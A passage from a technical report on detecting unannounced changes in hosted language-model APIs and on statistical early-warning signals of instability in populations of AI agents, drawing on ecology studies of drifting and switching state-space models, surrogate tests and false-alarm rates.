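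Eight changes in that time amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. This difference doesn't show that changes became more common, because there were so few events and the endpoints were different. Testing these endpoints hourly would cost an average of $0.52 each per year. Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that monitoring continues and that a website with live results is in preparation. The website could give analysts dates of changes that providers do not publish.

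### Deciding whether a change matters

Both tests react to any change, including a harmless one in hardware. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2025, test for a change in a chosen behaviour. An automatic scorer rates the old and new models' answers to the same prompts from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the two models, and the test bets on its predictions. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

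(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is the network, not AC1. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor is willing to ignore. If the real difference is within ε, no betting strategy is expected to make money. The test reports a change when wealth reaches 20, and the chance that it ever does so falsely is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. If wealth grew by 1% per prompt, the test would take about 300 prompts to report a change.

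Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models after removing their safety training. With the tolerance, ε, set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions. For translation, they set ε to the difference that adding examples to the prompt made. The test then detected a switch from Llama 3 to a better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. The test can miss a rare behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and it needs a reliable scorer. It also needs answers from the old model, so an outsider has to store them before an unannounced update.

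*Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes keeping such evidence routinely. Researchers whose main results depend on a hosted model would publish a drift-audit record containing a few probes with stable expected results (such as a valid output format or a refusal), machine-readable details of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the probes. The proposal is for research papers, but an operator could keep the same record for a population and add each version's share of traffic. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that operators set separate pass marks for different kinds of risk, because an overall score can hide a decline in one of them.

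### From a changed model to a changed population

A detected change in a model is weak evidence of how a population of agents using it will behave. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same research papers by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini, and found that the share accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points. Repeating a review with the same version changed few verdicts. But each model judged papers on its own. In a population, other agents might copy the stricter verdicts, argue against them or stop submitting work, so the total effect could be larger or smaller than the change in one reviewer.

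The outside tests also cover only part of what determines an agent's behaviour. Sending "x" to an API doesn't involve the agent's instructions, memory or tools, so a new checklist on a site like Moltbook could change how every agent behaves while the model still passes every test. A single fine-tuning step can also trigger an alarm without changing what agents do.

The tests are therefore most useful for supplying dates to the regression, which can estimate whether μ, λ or σ changed in the population's own record. A sensitive test may supply many dates. If 20 of them mark harmless updates, checking each at the 5% level would produce one false finding on average. Raising the threshold from 2.0 to about 3.0 standard errors would keep the chance of any false finding among the 20 near 5%. At that threshold, the rise in AC1 from 0.80 to 0.90 over two 500-hour segments would be borderline.

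## Models whose parameters drift or switch

An analyst who cuts the record at every update starts each segment with no data, even if the old and new versions behave similarly. The alternative is to fit one model to the whole record and let its parameters change. They can drift, moving slightly with every observation, or switch, jumping between a few fixed settings.

### A recovery rate that drifts

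At regular intervals, the linear recovery model is an autoregression, in which each value depends on the one before. If both of its coefficients can change, it becomes

x(t) = c(t) + φ(t)·x(t−1) + e(t)

φ(t) = φ(t−1) + w(t)

The new shock e(t) has variance s², and w(t) is a small random step with variance q. The second equation makes φ a random walk. The intercept c(t) follows its own random walk, and the equilibrium at time t is c(t)/(1 − φ(t)). Smith and colleagues' regression also lets the equilibrium move, but it holds λ constant within each window.

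In *Detecting dynamical changes in nonlinear time series using locally linear state‐space models*, Ives and Dakos (2012) proposed models of this kind for detecting regime shifts. The models can include several time lags or several variables. Ives and Dakos fit them by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed record most probable.

The Kalman filter estimates φ(t) one observation at a time. It stores the current estimate and the variance of that estimate's error. Suppose that the equilibrium is known to be zero, s² is 1 and q is 0.0001. The current estimate of φ is 0.80, its error variance is 0.0099 and the last observation was 2. One update then takes four steps:

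1. Add q to the error variance, because φ may have moved. It becomes 0.0100.
2. Forecast the next observation as 0.80 × 2 = 1.6. The variance of the forecast error is 2² × 0.0100 + 1 = 1.04.
3. Subtract the forecast from the actual observation. If that is 2.6, the error is 1.0.
4. Multiply the error by the gain, 2 × 0.0100/1.04 = 0.019, and add the result to the estimate. The new estimate is 0.819, and its error variance falls to 0.0096.

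If the last observation had been 0.1 instead of 2, the gain would have been only 0.001, because observing a system already close to its equilibrium provides almost no information about how fast it recovers.

### The window inside the filter

A drifting model has no explicit window, but q does the same job. A large q tells the filter that φ moves quickly, so old observations soon lose their influence. Once the filter has settled down, the weight of past data adds up to about

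memory = √((1 − φ²)/q) observations

This is also the number of observations over which φ typically drifts by as much as the error in its estimate. The table gives examples for φ = 0.8.

| Variance of each step, q | Typical movement of φ in 100 observations | Memory (observations) | Standard error of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.077 |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | 190 | 0.044 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 600 | 0.024 |

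Making q a hundred times smaller lengthens the memory only tenfold. As with a rolling window, a longer memory makes the estimate more precise but slower to follow changes. If φ rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 over 2,000 observations, a filter with a memory of 60 observations has a standard error nearly as large as the whole rise. A filter with a memory of 600 is more precise, but its estimate can lag behind φ by up to 0.03.

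Taranu, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Can we detect ecosystem critical transitions and signals of changing resilience*, use a version of these models in which the analyst sets the memory directly. Each step multiplies the weight of every past observation by a discount factor d, so the total weight approaches 1/(1 − d). A d of 0.95 gives a memory of 20 observations, and 0.99 gives 100. They acknowledge that the choice of d is arbitrary.

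Maximum likelihood avoids that choice by estimating q from the data. It also lets us test whether φ changed, by comparing the best model with a drifting φ to the best model with a constant one. Because q is a variance and can't be negative, the usual test is too cautious when the true q is zero. Dakos and colleagues describe the correction, which averages the p-values from two distributions. With one drifting coefficient, this halves the p-value, so 0.08 becomes 0.04.

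They applied the method to the simulated grazing collapse described earlier and found very strong evidence that φ had changed (P < 0.0001). The fitted φ moved by about 0.015 per step. By the formula above, which ignores measurement error, that rate corresponds to a memory of roughly 60 observations while φ is low, compared with the 485 in their rolling window.

### Separating measurement noise from the system's own noise

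A state-space model treats the true value x(t) as hidden and adds an equation for what the analyst sees:

observed value = x(t) + measurement error

A shock to the system fades over several observations, while an independent measurement error affects only one. With enough data, the model can therefore recover the true φ even though measurement errors lower the observed AC1.

The filter now estimates the hidden value as well as φ. Suppose the forecast is 1.6, the reading is 2.6 and the system's shocks have a variance of 1. If measurement errors have a variance of 0.5, the filter attributes two thirds of the gap between forecast and reading to the shocks and estimates the hidden value at about 2.27. If the errors have a variance of 3, it attributes only a quarter of the gap to the shocks and estimates the value at 1.85. These figures ignore uncertainty about the previous value.

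*Mean Shift Detection for State Space Models* gives a practical reason to separate the two equations. When road sensors estimate travel time, a rise in the hidden average could mean congestion, whereas a shift in the observations alone could mean a biased measurement. Similarly, a rise in messages labeled hostile could come from the agents or from a new version of the labeling model.

The separation between a system's shocks and measurement error can be fragile. Dakos and colleagues fitted the grazing record with one time lag and with three. With one lag, the standard deviation was 0.154 for the shocks and 0.113 for measurement error. With three lags, it was 0.116 for the shocks and 0.141 for measurement error, so measurement error became the larger source of noise. The one-lag version scored better on AIC, a standard measure for comparing models, by only 0.8, which is far too little to choose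 between them.

If φ is close to zero, the system's shocks last for only one observation, as measurement errors do, so the two cannot be separated. When an update to the measuring tool makes the labels noisier, a model with a single measurement variance for the whole record would give a lower estimate of φ, which would look like faster recovery. The analyst has to allow a different measurement variance after the update.

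### How well drifting models perform

In the grazing simulation, the one-lag and three-lag models fitted almost equally well but gave very different warnings of the collapse. In the one-lag model, φ rose as the collapse approached, with a Kendall's τ of 0.736. For the three-lag model, Dakos and colleagues used the characteristic root, which combines the three coefficients into one measure of how slowly disturbances fade. The root had a τ of only 0.164 and sometimes exceeded 1, which would mean that the system was unstable.

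The rolling window had a higher τ, at 0.944, but that doesn't show it was the better method, because overlapping windows produce a smooth curve, which raises τ.

Taranu and colleagues tested drifting models on harder data. They simulated a lake in which phosphorus builds up until the water turns murky, then blurred the record as mud does when it mixes and compacts. This reduced 400 years to 57 data points. Across 100 simulated lakes, AC1 in a rolling window did not rise consistently before the transition. In many runs, the estimate of φ from Ives and Dakos's state-space model passed 1, the point of instability, long before the lake tipped.

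The highest estimate usually occurred near the true transition, but an operator can recognise a peak only after it has passed. The estimates also stayed near 1 in two simulated lakes that had no tipping point, so a value near 1 was poor evidence of danger in such short records.

Results from real sediment were mixed. In Roxton Pond in Quebec, φ approached 1 around 1990, when pigments from cyanobacteria increased sharply. In Lake Anarry in Ireland, the estimate of φ stayed near 1 for most of the record, and models with two, three and four lags fitted equally well.

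Bayesian versions add prior assumptions to keep the estimate of φ from following every chance fluctuation. *Probabilistic early warning signals* (Laitinen, Dakos and Lahti, 2021) replaced the random walk with a Gaussian process, which assumes that φ follows a smooth curve. A length scale determines how far apart two moments must be before their values of φ become largely unrelated. The model produces a range of plausible curves, and the share that rise over time measures the strength of the warning.

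In a simulation of 250 series that approached a shift and 250 that didn't, with an average of 93 observations each, both drifting models tested detected more of the approaching shifts than a rolling window did. The non-Bayesian model also raised considerably more false alarms. The Bayesian model had the best overall score at most levels of measurement error, although no method estimated AC1 noticeably more accurately than the others.

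On real data, the methods sometimes disagreed sharply. For a gut bacterium that collapsed in one person, τ was 0.947 with a rolling window and 0.823 with the Bayesian model, but 0.008 with the other drifting model. The collapse also coincided with food poisoning, so it may not have been a tipping point. For the two remaining records, ocean sediment (0.616) and cyanobacteria (0.698), the published results list the same τ for both non-Bayesian methods. At least one of these entries is probably a copying error.

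Laitinen and colleagues warn that their smooth curves can miss rapid events. In their simulations, they set the length scale to the length of the whole series, which brings out long trends but would blur a model update. For the real records, they chose shorter length scales case by case.

In a later study, Laitinen and Lahti pooled several series by giving them all the same φ(t). They tested the method on simulated communities of plants and pollinators, where it detected 71% of approaching collapses, compared with 51% for the average of the separate AC1 values and 31% to 40% for three other methods. False alarm rates were similar. With only 50 observations per series, it still detected about half of the collapses, while the other methods did little better than chance.

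Pooling could help an operator who monitors many similar, separate communities of agents. It is less suitable for agents that influence one another, because the model leaves out all interactions. In the earlier example of a population close to instability, a pooled model would estimate φ to be near 0.30, the value for each agent's own behavior, even though φ for the average is 0.90.

Other researchers have used models with drifting parameters to study how species interact. The University of Washington's *Time-Varying Vector Autogressive State-Space (TVVARSS) models* describes a Bayesian package, based on the work of Ives and Dakos, for tracking these interactions in kelp forests.

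### Regimes that switch

The economist James Hamilton developed the best-known switching model in 1989 to describe how the American economy moves between growth and recession. The system is always in one of a few regimes, each with its own parameters:

x(t) = c(regime) + φ(regime)·x(t−1) + noise

The regime is hidden and changes at random, and a transition matrix gives the probability of each move from one observation to the next. In this example, a population of agents recovers quickly in one regime (φ = 0.50) and slowly in the other (φ = 0.95).

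| Current regime | Next is fast | Next is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A regime that continues with probability p at each observation lasts 1/(1 − p) observations on average, so the fast regime lasts 50 and the slow one 20. In the long run, the population spends 0.02/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 29%, of its time in the slow regime.

A regime's filtered probability is its probability given the data so far. Suppose the slow regime has a probability of 10%. Before the next observation arrives, the transition matrix changes this to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.3%. If the last value was 3, the fast regime forecasts 1.5 and the slow one 2.85. With a noise variance of 1 and an equilibrium of zero in both regimes, a new value of 3 is about three times as probable under the slow regime. This raises the slow regime's probability to 28%, and another value of 3 would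 raise it to 54%.

Researchers studying a past event can also use later data to work out which regime the system was in. These smoothed probabilities are usually much closer to 0 or 1, but an operator watching a live population can't calculate them yet.

In a threshold model, the second type that Ives and Dakos proposed, the system switches whenever the measured series crosses a certain level, rather than at random. Dakos and colleagues fitted a threshold model to 500 observations from a simulated resource that kept jumping between abundance and collapse. Two sets of coefficients fitted significantly better than one (P < 0.0001). This is evidence that two states exist, but it was available only after the system had visited both.

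### Stability within and across regimes

In the example, the recovery time is about 1.4 observations in the fast regime and 19.5 in the slow one. The slow regime lasts only 20 observations on average, so the population often leaves it after about one recovery time. The variance formula for a system that stays in one regime would therefore overstate how widely the population fluctuates during a typical visit to the slow regime.

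A population can be stable overall even if one of its regimes is not. Suppose that each step's φ is an independent random draw and that the noise has variance s². Squaring both sides of x(t) = φ(t)·x(t−1) + noise and averaging gives

new mean square = E[φ²] × old mean square + s²

E[φ²] is the average of φ². If it is below 1, the mean square settles at s²/(1 − E[φ²]), a property called mean-square stability. If φ is 1.05 a fifth of the time and 0.5 otherwise, then

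E[φ²] = 0.2 × 1.1025 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.42

Disturbances grow by 5% in the unstable steps, but the other steps more than offset this growth. The condition would hold until the unstable regime took up almost 88% of the time.

The condition assumes independent draws, but a model version or an instruction file usually stays in place for many steps. If the unstable regime continues from one step to the next with probability p, the mean square of the disturbance grows without limit whenever p × 1.1025 is at least 1. This happens once the regime lasts about 11 steps on average, even if it takes up only a fifth of the time. If it lasts 20 steps on average, about one visit in twenty lasts at least 60 steps, and a disturbance grows almost nineteenfold in 60 steps. In this linear model the population would still return after each such visit, but a real population might by then have crossed into another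 state.

Switching between stable regimes can make disturbances grow in the long run, but only if the model has more than one variable. With one variable, every step shrinks the disturbance because it multiplies its size by a number smaller than 1. Suppose there are two groups of agents. In regime A, each group keeps half of its own distance from equilibrium at each step, and group 1 also adds twice group 2's distance. In regime B, each group still keeps half of its own distance, but group 2 adds twice group 1's distance instead. The table shows what happens to a disturbance that begins in group 2.

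| Step | Regime A throughout (group 1, group 2) | Alternating A and B (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.0, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.1 |

Under either regime alone, the disturbance grows briefly and then dies away. When the regimes alternate at every step, each amplifies the part of the disturbance that the other just enlarged. If each regime lasts at least five steps, the disturbance has time to shrink and the population is stable again.

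Rapid updates could therefore destabilize a population even if every version passes a stability test by itself. So an analyst has to know how often regimes change, as well as how each one behaves. The example here is invented, so it isn't evidence that rapid updates destabilize populations of AI agents.

### Regimes that nobody has seen before

Switching models use data efficiently when regimes recur, because each visit to a regime adds to the same estimate. In the two-regime example, estimating λ in the slow regime with a 20% error takes 50 recovery times, or about 975 observations. Collecting them would take roughly 50 visits, in a record of about 3,400 observations. Agent populations may have recurring regimes, such as working hours and nights, normal service and outages, or two model versions that share the traffic.

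A new model version may not resemble any version in the record. Hamilton's model still has to assign it to a known regime, because the probabilities of the known regimes add up to 100%. A version with a φ of 0.80 would appear as the slow regime, the fast regime or frequent switching between them. Forecast errors that don't match any known regime suggest a new one.

The model also assumes that the chance of leaving a regime stays constant, whether the regime has lasted five observations or 500. It therefore can't represent a regime that becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. The transition matrix can be used to calculate how often switches occur on average, but not to tell when the next one is close.

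Some models don't fix the number of regimes in advance. In a one-way model, the system can only stay in its current regime or move to a new one. With a Dirichlet process, it can also return to an earlier regime. After n switches, the next switch leads to a new regime with probability a/(n + a), where the analyst chooses a. If a is 1, that probability is 10% after nine switches.

A model that allows its parameters to switch can need hundreds of observations to detect a switch. Suppose a population has had a φ of 0.80 and an unannounced update raises it to 0.90. The model gives a 1 in 500 chance of a new regime at each step and initially treats all values of φ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The new regime would take about 345 observations, on average, to become as probable as the old one. If a log shows the date of the update, the analyst can start with even odds that the regime changed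 on that date, and about 80 observations are enough. Estimating the new recovery rate, 1 − φ, with a 20% error still takes about 475.

Data from earlier versions can help if the new one is similar. If past values of φ clustered around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, knowing this is as informative as about 144 observations of a typical version. But this knowledge is most misleading when a version is unusually unstable, because it makes that version look normal. If a new version has a φ of 0.95 and the analyst combines its first 50 observations with this knowledge, the estimate would be about 0.88, which implies a recovery time of 8 observations instead of the true 19.5.

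### Drift and switching on the same record

Taranu and colleagues applied both approaches to the same simulated lakes, using a threshold model as the switching method. In a noisy version, the lake repeatedly turned murky and cleared again before it changed for good. The threshold model placed the change well before the clear state became impossible, because the lake had already spent time in the murky state. In the drifting model, φ passed 1 only after that point.

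A drifting model tends to represent a jump as gradual change, and a switching model tends to represent gradual change as jumps. Suppose an update makes φ jump from 0.80 to 0.90. A drifting model with a memory of 200 observations shows φ climbing for most of the next 200 observations, much as it would before a tipping point. A model that switches between 0.80 and 0.90, with regimes lasting 200 observations on average, also takes about 200 observations to assign the new regime the higher probability, but it correctly describes the change as a jump.

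If φ instead rises evenly over 2,000 observations, the drifting model's estimate lags by about 0.01. The switching model treats 0.80 as more likely for at least half of the rise, because φ is still closer to 0.80 than to 0.90, and then jumps to 0.90. If φ continued to 0.95, the switching model would still place the population in its 0.90 regime, because it can only choose between levels of instability it has already learned.

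Some state-space models combine drift and switching. The University of Liverpool's *State-space models with change points for regime shift detection* provides code for models that include trends, steps, changes in trend, and both process and observation noise. *Region-wide changes in marine ecosystem dynamics* used state-space models to distinguish trends from steps in more than 300 ecological series from seven marine regions around the UK.

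For agents with a deployment log, a simple way to combine drift and switching is to let φ drift slowly between updates and raise the filter's uncertainty on each logged date. With a q of 0.000001, the standard error of φ is normally about 0.024. Adding 0.04 to the error variance on the day of an update raises the standard error to about 0.20, so the filter estimates the new φ mainly from new data. If the new φ is 0.90, the standard error falls to about 0.06 after 50 observations. The intercept needs the same treatment, because the update may also move the equilibrium.

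The filter can then adapt quickly to a known update and still follow a slow decline between updates. A silent update would still look like drift. Raising the uncertainty after every surprising stretch of data as well would shorten the filter's memory just when detecting slower recovery requires a long one.

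## Testing whether a warning trend is more than chance

Drifting models and rolling windows can both show AC1 rising when a system's stability has not changed. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a simulated stable system in which AC1 rose by chance, with a Kendall's τ of 0.7. To judge such a trend, an analyst needs to know how often a stable system would produce one as strong, given the same record length, window and detrending.

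### Why the textbook test fails

If n values are independent and in random order, τ is zero on average and its variance is

variance of τ = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The grazing simulation used earlier to explain the rolling window had 486 windows, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.03. Any τ beyond ±0.06 would therefore be significant at the 5% level. But neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so a run of large knocks that enters one window keeps the indicator high in hundreds of later ones.

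Boettiger and Hastings computed τ for hundreds of simulated stable series, using a window of half the record, and the values covered almost the whole possible range. If the values were spread evenly from −1 to +1, the textbook test would find a significant rising or falling trend in about 94% of stable series, and 15% would have a τ of at least 0.7.

Longer windows make a high Kendall's τ more likely to arise by chance. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 series from a harvested population under constant conditions. One series in ten exceeded a certain τ when the window was 5% of the record, and four in ten exceeded it when the window was half the record.

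They recommend a corrected formula that increases the variance of τ according to how strongly the indicator values are correlated. It matched the true spread of τ well in their simulations, but they tested it with a window of 100 points in a record of 12,000. Their results don't show that it works when the window is half the record, where the distribution of τ is much flatter than the bell curve the formula assumes.

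### A surrogate test, step by step

Surrogate data avoid the need for a formula. The analyst generates many artificial series with no trend in stability and checks how often they produce a τ as high as the observed one:

1. Smooth the record, subtract the smooth curve and fit an autoregression with a constant φ to what remains.
2. Use the fitted model to generate 1,000 series as long as the record, and add the smooth curve to each.
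3. Detrend every series with the same method and bandwidth as the real record, and delete the same missing observations.
4. Compute the indicator in the same window, then τ.
5. Count the surrogates whose τ is at least as high as the observed one. Add one to this count, and divide by the number of surrogates plus one.

For example, if the detrended record has a variance of 1 and an AC1 of 0.80, each surrogate value is 0.80 times the previous one plus a random shock with a variance of 1 − 0.80², or 0.36. If the observed τ is 0.70 and 148 of the 1,000 surrogates have a τ at least that high, the p-value is 149/1,001, or about 15%, so a trend this strong would not be unusual by chance.

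Detrending the surrogates matters because detrending can create a trend. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report that detrending strengthened some trends in their short records and reversed others. They therefore relied on the raw data and used 1,000 autoregressive surrogates for each population.

A small p-value means that the null model would rarely produce a trend this strong. As Chen and colleagues point out, a p-value of 0.1% doesn't mean that a critical transition is 99.9% likely. An unmodelled update or a change in the mix of agents could also have caused the trend.

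### What surrogates preserve

Analysts can also make surrogates by altering the record itself. Shuffling puts the observations in random order. Phase randomisation treats the record as a sum of waves, shifts each wave's starting point at random without changing its size, and adds the waves up again.

| Surrogate | Preserves | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Every value, and so the mean and variance | Correlation between neighbouring observations |
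| Phase-randomised | Mean, variance and autocorrelation at every lag | The dates of any changes, and the shape of the distribution |
| Fitted autoregression | The mean, φ and noise strength | Anything outside the model, such as daily cycles |

Shuffled surrogates make ordinary fluctuations look extreme. In a stable series with an AC1 of 0.8, the variance measured in a long window fluctuates about twice as widely as in shuffled copies. Kendall's τ doesn't depend on the size of these fluctuations, so shuffling distorts a test based on τ less, as long as the window covers many recovery times.

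Rocha (2021), in *Ecosystems are showing symptoms of resilience loss*, used shuffling to check results from satellite records. For each of 500 places with at least three warning signs, he compared the record with ten shuffled versions, which had significantly lower autocorrelation. But shuffling removes autocorrelation from any record, even a stable ecosystem's, so this comparison can't show that resilience had declined.

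Phase randomisation and a well-fitted autoregression avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues fitted a slightly more general model, which also lets past shocks affect the present directly, and its surrogates closely reproduced the true distribution of τ. Phase randomisation and autoregression still assume a stationary system, however. If an update shifted the average halfway through the record, phase randomisation would turn the step into slow waves spread over the whole series.

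### How many false alarms a useful detector raises

A test with few false alarms may miss most real dangers. To measure this trade-off, Boettiger and Hastings compared two models. The null model is the linear recovery model with constant parameters. In the alternative model, a quantity r falls at a steady rate and the recovery rate is 2√r, so the system reaches a fold bifurcation when r reaches zero.

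They fitted both models to three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of *Daphnia* (water fleas) and an Antarctic ice core. For each record, they simulated 500 series from each fitted model. They then compared two warning signals, the τ of the variance and a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the alternative model fits than the null.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of approaching transitions detected against the share of stable series that raise false alarms, at every alarm threshold. The table gives two points from each curve.

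| Record | Data points | False alarms at 90% detection (variance, likelihood) | Detection at 5% false alarms (variance, likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49%, 55% | 25%, 61% |
| *Daphnia* | 16 | 81%, 35% | 5%, 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93%, 0% | 5%, 100% |

For the ice-core data, the variance trend detected 90% of transitions with a 90% false alarm rate, which is no better than raising alarms at random 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio did much better on these data, but the comparison favoured it because the test series came from the two models it compares. The ice-core data had also been interpolated, which Boettiger and Hastings themselves warn creates artificial autocorrelation.

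Even the best result for the variance trend, a 49% false-alarm rate at 90% detection, would be hard to use. If 10 of 1,000 populations were approaching a tipping point, the operator would get 9 correct alarms and about 485 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can delay warnings or miss declines. In the experiments with single-celled predators described earlier, Clements and Ozgul could raise an alarm up to 16 days before the bifurcation if an indicator needed to move only one standard deviation from its earlier average. However, that threshold also gave false alarms for more than half of stable populations. Requiring two standard deviations reduced the false alarm rate to about 10% and still detected up to 65% of real declines.

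Too little data can also hide a real approach to a transition, so a flat indicator in a short record is not evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues simulated populations moving towards a transition and found that τ was mostly positive with 2,000 or more observations. With 200 or fewer, positive and negative values were about equally common, as they would be in a stable system.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

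In 1968, the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that relied on a mistaken use of probability. An expert witness had calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. But among millions of people, more than one might match. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the chance that an innocent person matches as if it were the chance that a matching person is innocent.

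Studies of past collapses can make a similar mistake if they include only systems that collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, the same two researchers simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They held every parameter constant, so the population was not approaching a bifurcation.

In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. The paper gives the total as both 20,000 and 1,000 runs, but only 20,000 fits its statement that such collapses occur in about 1% of simulations. Because of the long excursions described earlier, variance and AC1 tended to rise more before these collapses than in runs not selected for collapsing.

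Every selected population did collapse, but at the time of the warning each was still strongly drawn back towards its equilibrium and would probably have recovered, so these warnings don't count as successes. If an operator raised an alarm on seeing the same pattern in a live population, it would usually be false. Cutting off the final excursion doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows exactly where it began.

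A model-based estimate similar to the likelihood method showed no drift towards a bifurcation in any of the 266 runs, although according to the paper this method can also be affected by the bias. The dependable remedy is to study every replicate, including those that survived. For AI agents, that means keeping the logs of all communities and choosing which to analyse before knowing which failed.

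Jarvis-Cross and colleagues used an experiment designed this way. Four *Daphnia* populations stayed at 10°C, too cold for a parasite to spread. Another four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and, on day 60, reached the temperature at which an epidemic becomes possible. Warning signals were nearly as common in the cold populations as in the warming ones. But the researchers sampled only every third day, so each 15-day window held about five observations, far too few to estimate AC1 reliably.

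### Tests on lakes and bee colonies

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined plankton in nine lakes and found evidence of a fold-type transition in only four of the 18 plankton groups. Other abrupt shifts appeared to have different causes. Lakes should be a favourable case, since shallow lakes are the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect critical slowing down, according to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes.

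They then tested warning signals on 44 series that led to such a transition and 242 that did not. The table gives the probability that each of the four window-based methods classified a series correctly. Expanding-window methods keep all past data and raise an alarm when an indicator moves far enough from its earlier average. Multivariate methods combine data from several species.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
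|---|---|---|
| Several species, expanding window | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| One species, expanding window | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Several species, rolling window | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| One species, rolling window | Near 0.5 | 0.29 |

Even the best result, 0.71, had a 95% credible interval of 0.47 to 0.87, which includes the level expected from guessing. These figures are also optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the detrending method that worked best on lakes whose fate they already knew. An operator monitoring live agents doesn't yet know their fate, so they should fix the settings in advance and expect worse results.

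EWSNet, a machine-learning model, detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but also raised false alarms on 80% of the series without transitions. At those rates, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones on the same mix of 44 series with transitions and 242 without. About 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. A version trained on rescaled data detected 12% of the transitions and raised false alarms on 23% of the series without them.

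Beekeepers would also benefit from a warning, since an infested colony can collapse within a year or two. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with a parasitic mite, and four of these collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018.

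The next table uses AUC, as in the tests for changed models, to show how well trends in three measures separated the two groups.

| Measure | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| AC1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group and one score per hive, chance alone typically moves the AUC about 0.19 away from 0.5, so none of these figures clearly differs from guessing. The researchers chose the best threshold for mean temperature using the same hives. With the 20-minute data, that threshold eventually triggered an alarm in all ten hives. The median alarm date was 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the treated ones.

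Simulations suggest that the records were also too short. In the colony model that Proverbio and colleagues used, the recovery rate falls by about 28%, from 0.078 to 0.056 per day, as forager deaths increase. The earlier formula gives a typical error of about 29% for a one-year window, which is as large as the change. They found no lasting significant trend in one-year simulations, but found significant trends after about 1,600 days, which they describe as about four years. However, each test used a separate record of that length for each of ten death rates, or roughly 44 years of data in total.

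Hive temperature was also an imperfect measure of colony strength because it sometimes stayed stable while the number of bees fell. Operators of AI agents face a similar risk if they choose to monitor message counts because they are easy to collect. Before relying on AC1, operators should check whether the quantity they measure tracks the outcome they care about, and whether a simpler sign, such as a drop in completed tasks, predicts failure better.

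### A null model that includes turnover

All three kinds of surrogate assume that the system stays the same throughout the record, so for AI agents a rejected null may mean only that agents or model versions changed. Even ordinary growth can lead to a rejection. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* shows that exponential growth, logistic growth and logarithmic decay can raise both the standard deviation and AC1 in raw data. Detrending removed these false positives in the systems the paper examined, but it does not fully remove a sudden step or correct for a change in the mix of agents.

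A suitable null model for a fast-changing population would keep recovery constant and let everything else change as it normally does. An analyst could build one as follows:

1. Estimate φ for each type of agent from a period before the one being tested, and keep it fixed.
2. Place model updates on their logged dates. Draw their effects on the average and the noise from those of earlier updates. Add silent updates at random, at the rate found by outside tests.
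3. Let agents arrive at the recorded rate. Draw their activity and length of stay from past records, and remove agents with the same owner together if that is how they usually leave.
4. Add up the agents' contributions, then apply the detrending, window and ranking from the ordinary surrogate test.

If agents influence one another, the null simulation should keep that influence at its original strength. If the simulation also included a rise in imitation that was destabilizing the real population, it would reproduce the warning trend, and a correct warning would look like chance.

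Suppose the record lasts 150 days, the window is 100 days, and one update shifts the average by much more than the usual fluctuations, producing the false signal described earlier. If the update is equally likely on any day, τ reaches 0.9 in about 16% of populations, even though recovery never changes. Stationary surrogates with evenly spread τ values would reach 0.9 only 5% of the time, so they would underestimate the false-alarm rate by a factor of about three.

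Logging the date of an update makes the test more specific. If the update happened on day 100, almost every series simulated with a step on that day has a τ close to 1, so an observed τ of 0.95 is no evidence of slower recovery. If the log contains no large update, the simulations have no such step, and the same τ is much stronger evidence.

Gradual turnover has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a growing share of slow agents raised the AC1 of the total from 0.42 to 0.66. With windows of 500 observations, that rise is several times its standard error, so a test against a stationary null would reject the null. Simulations with the recorded arrivals and departures would show about the same rise, so the observed rise would rank near the middle of the simulated ones.

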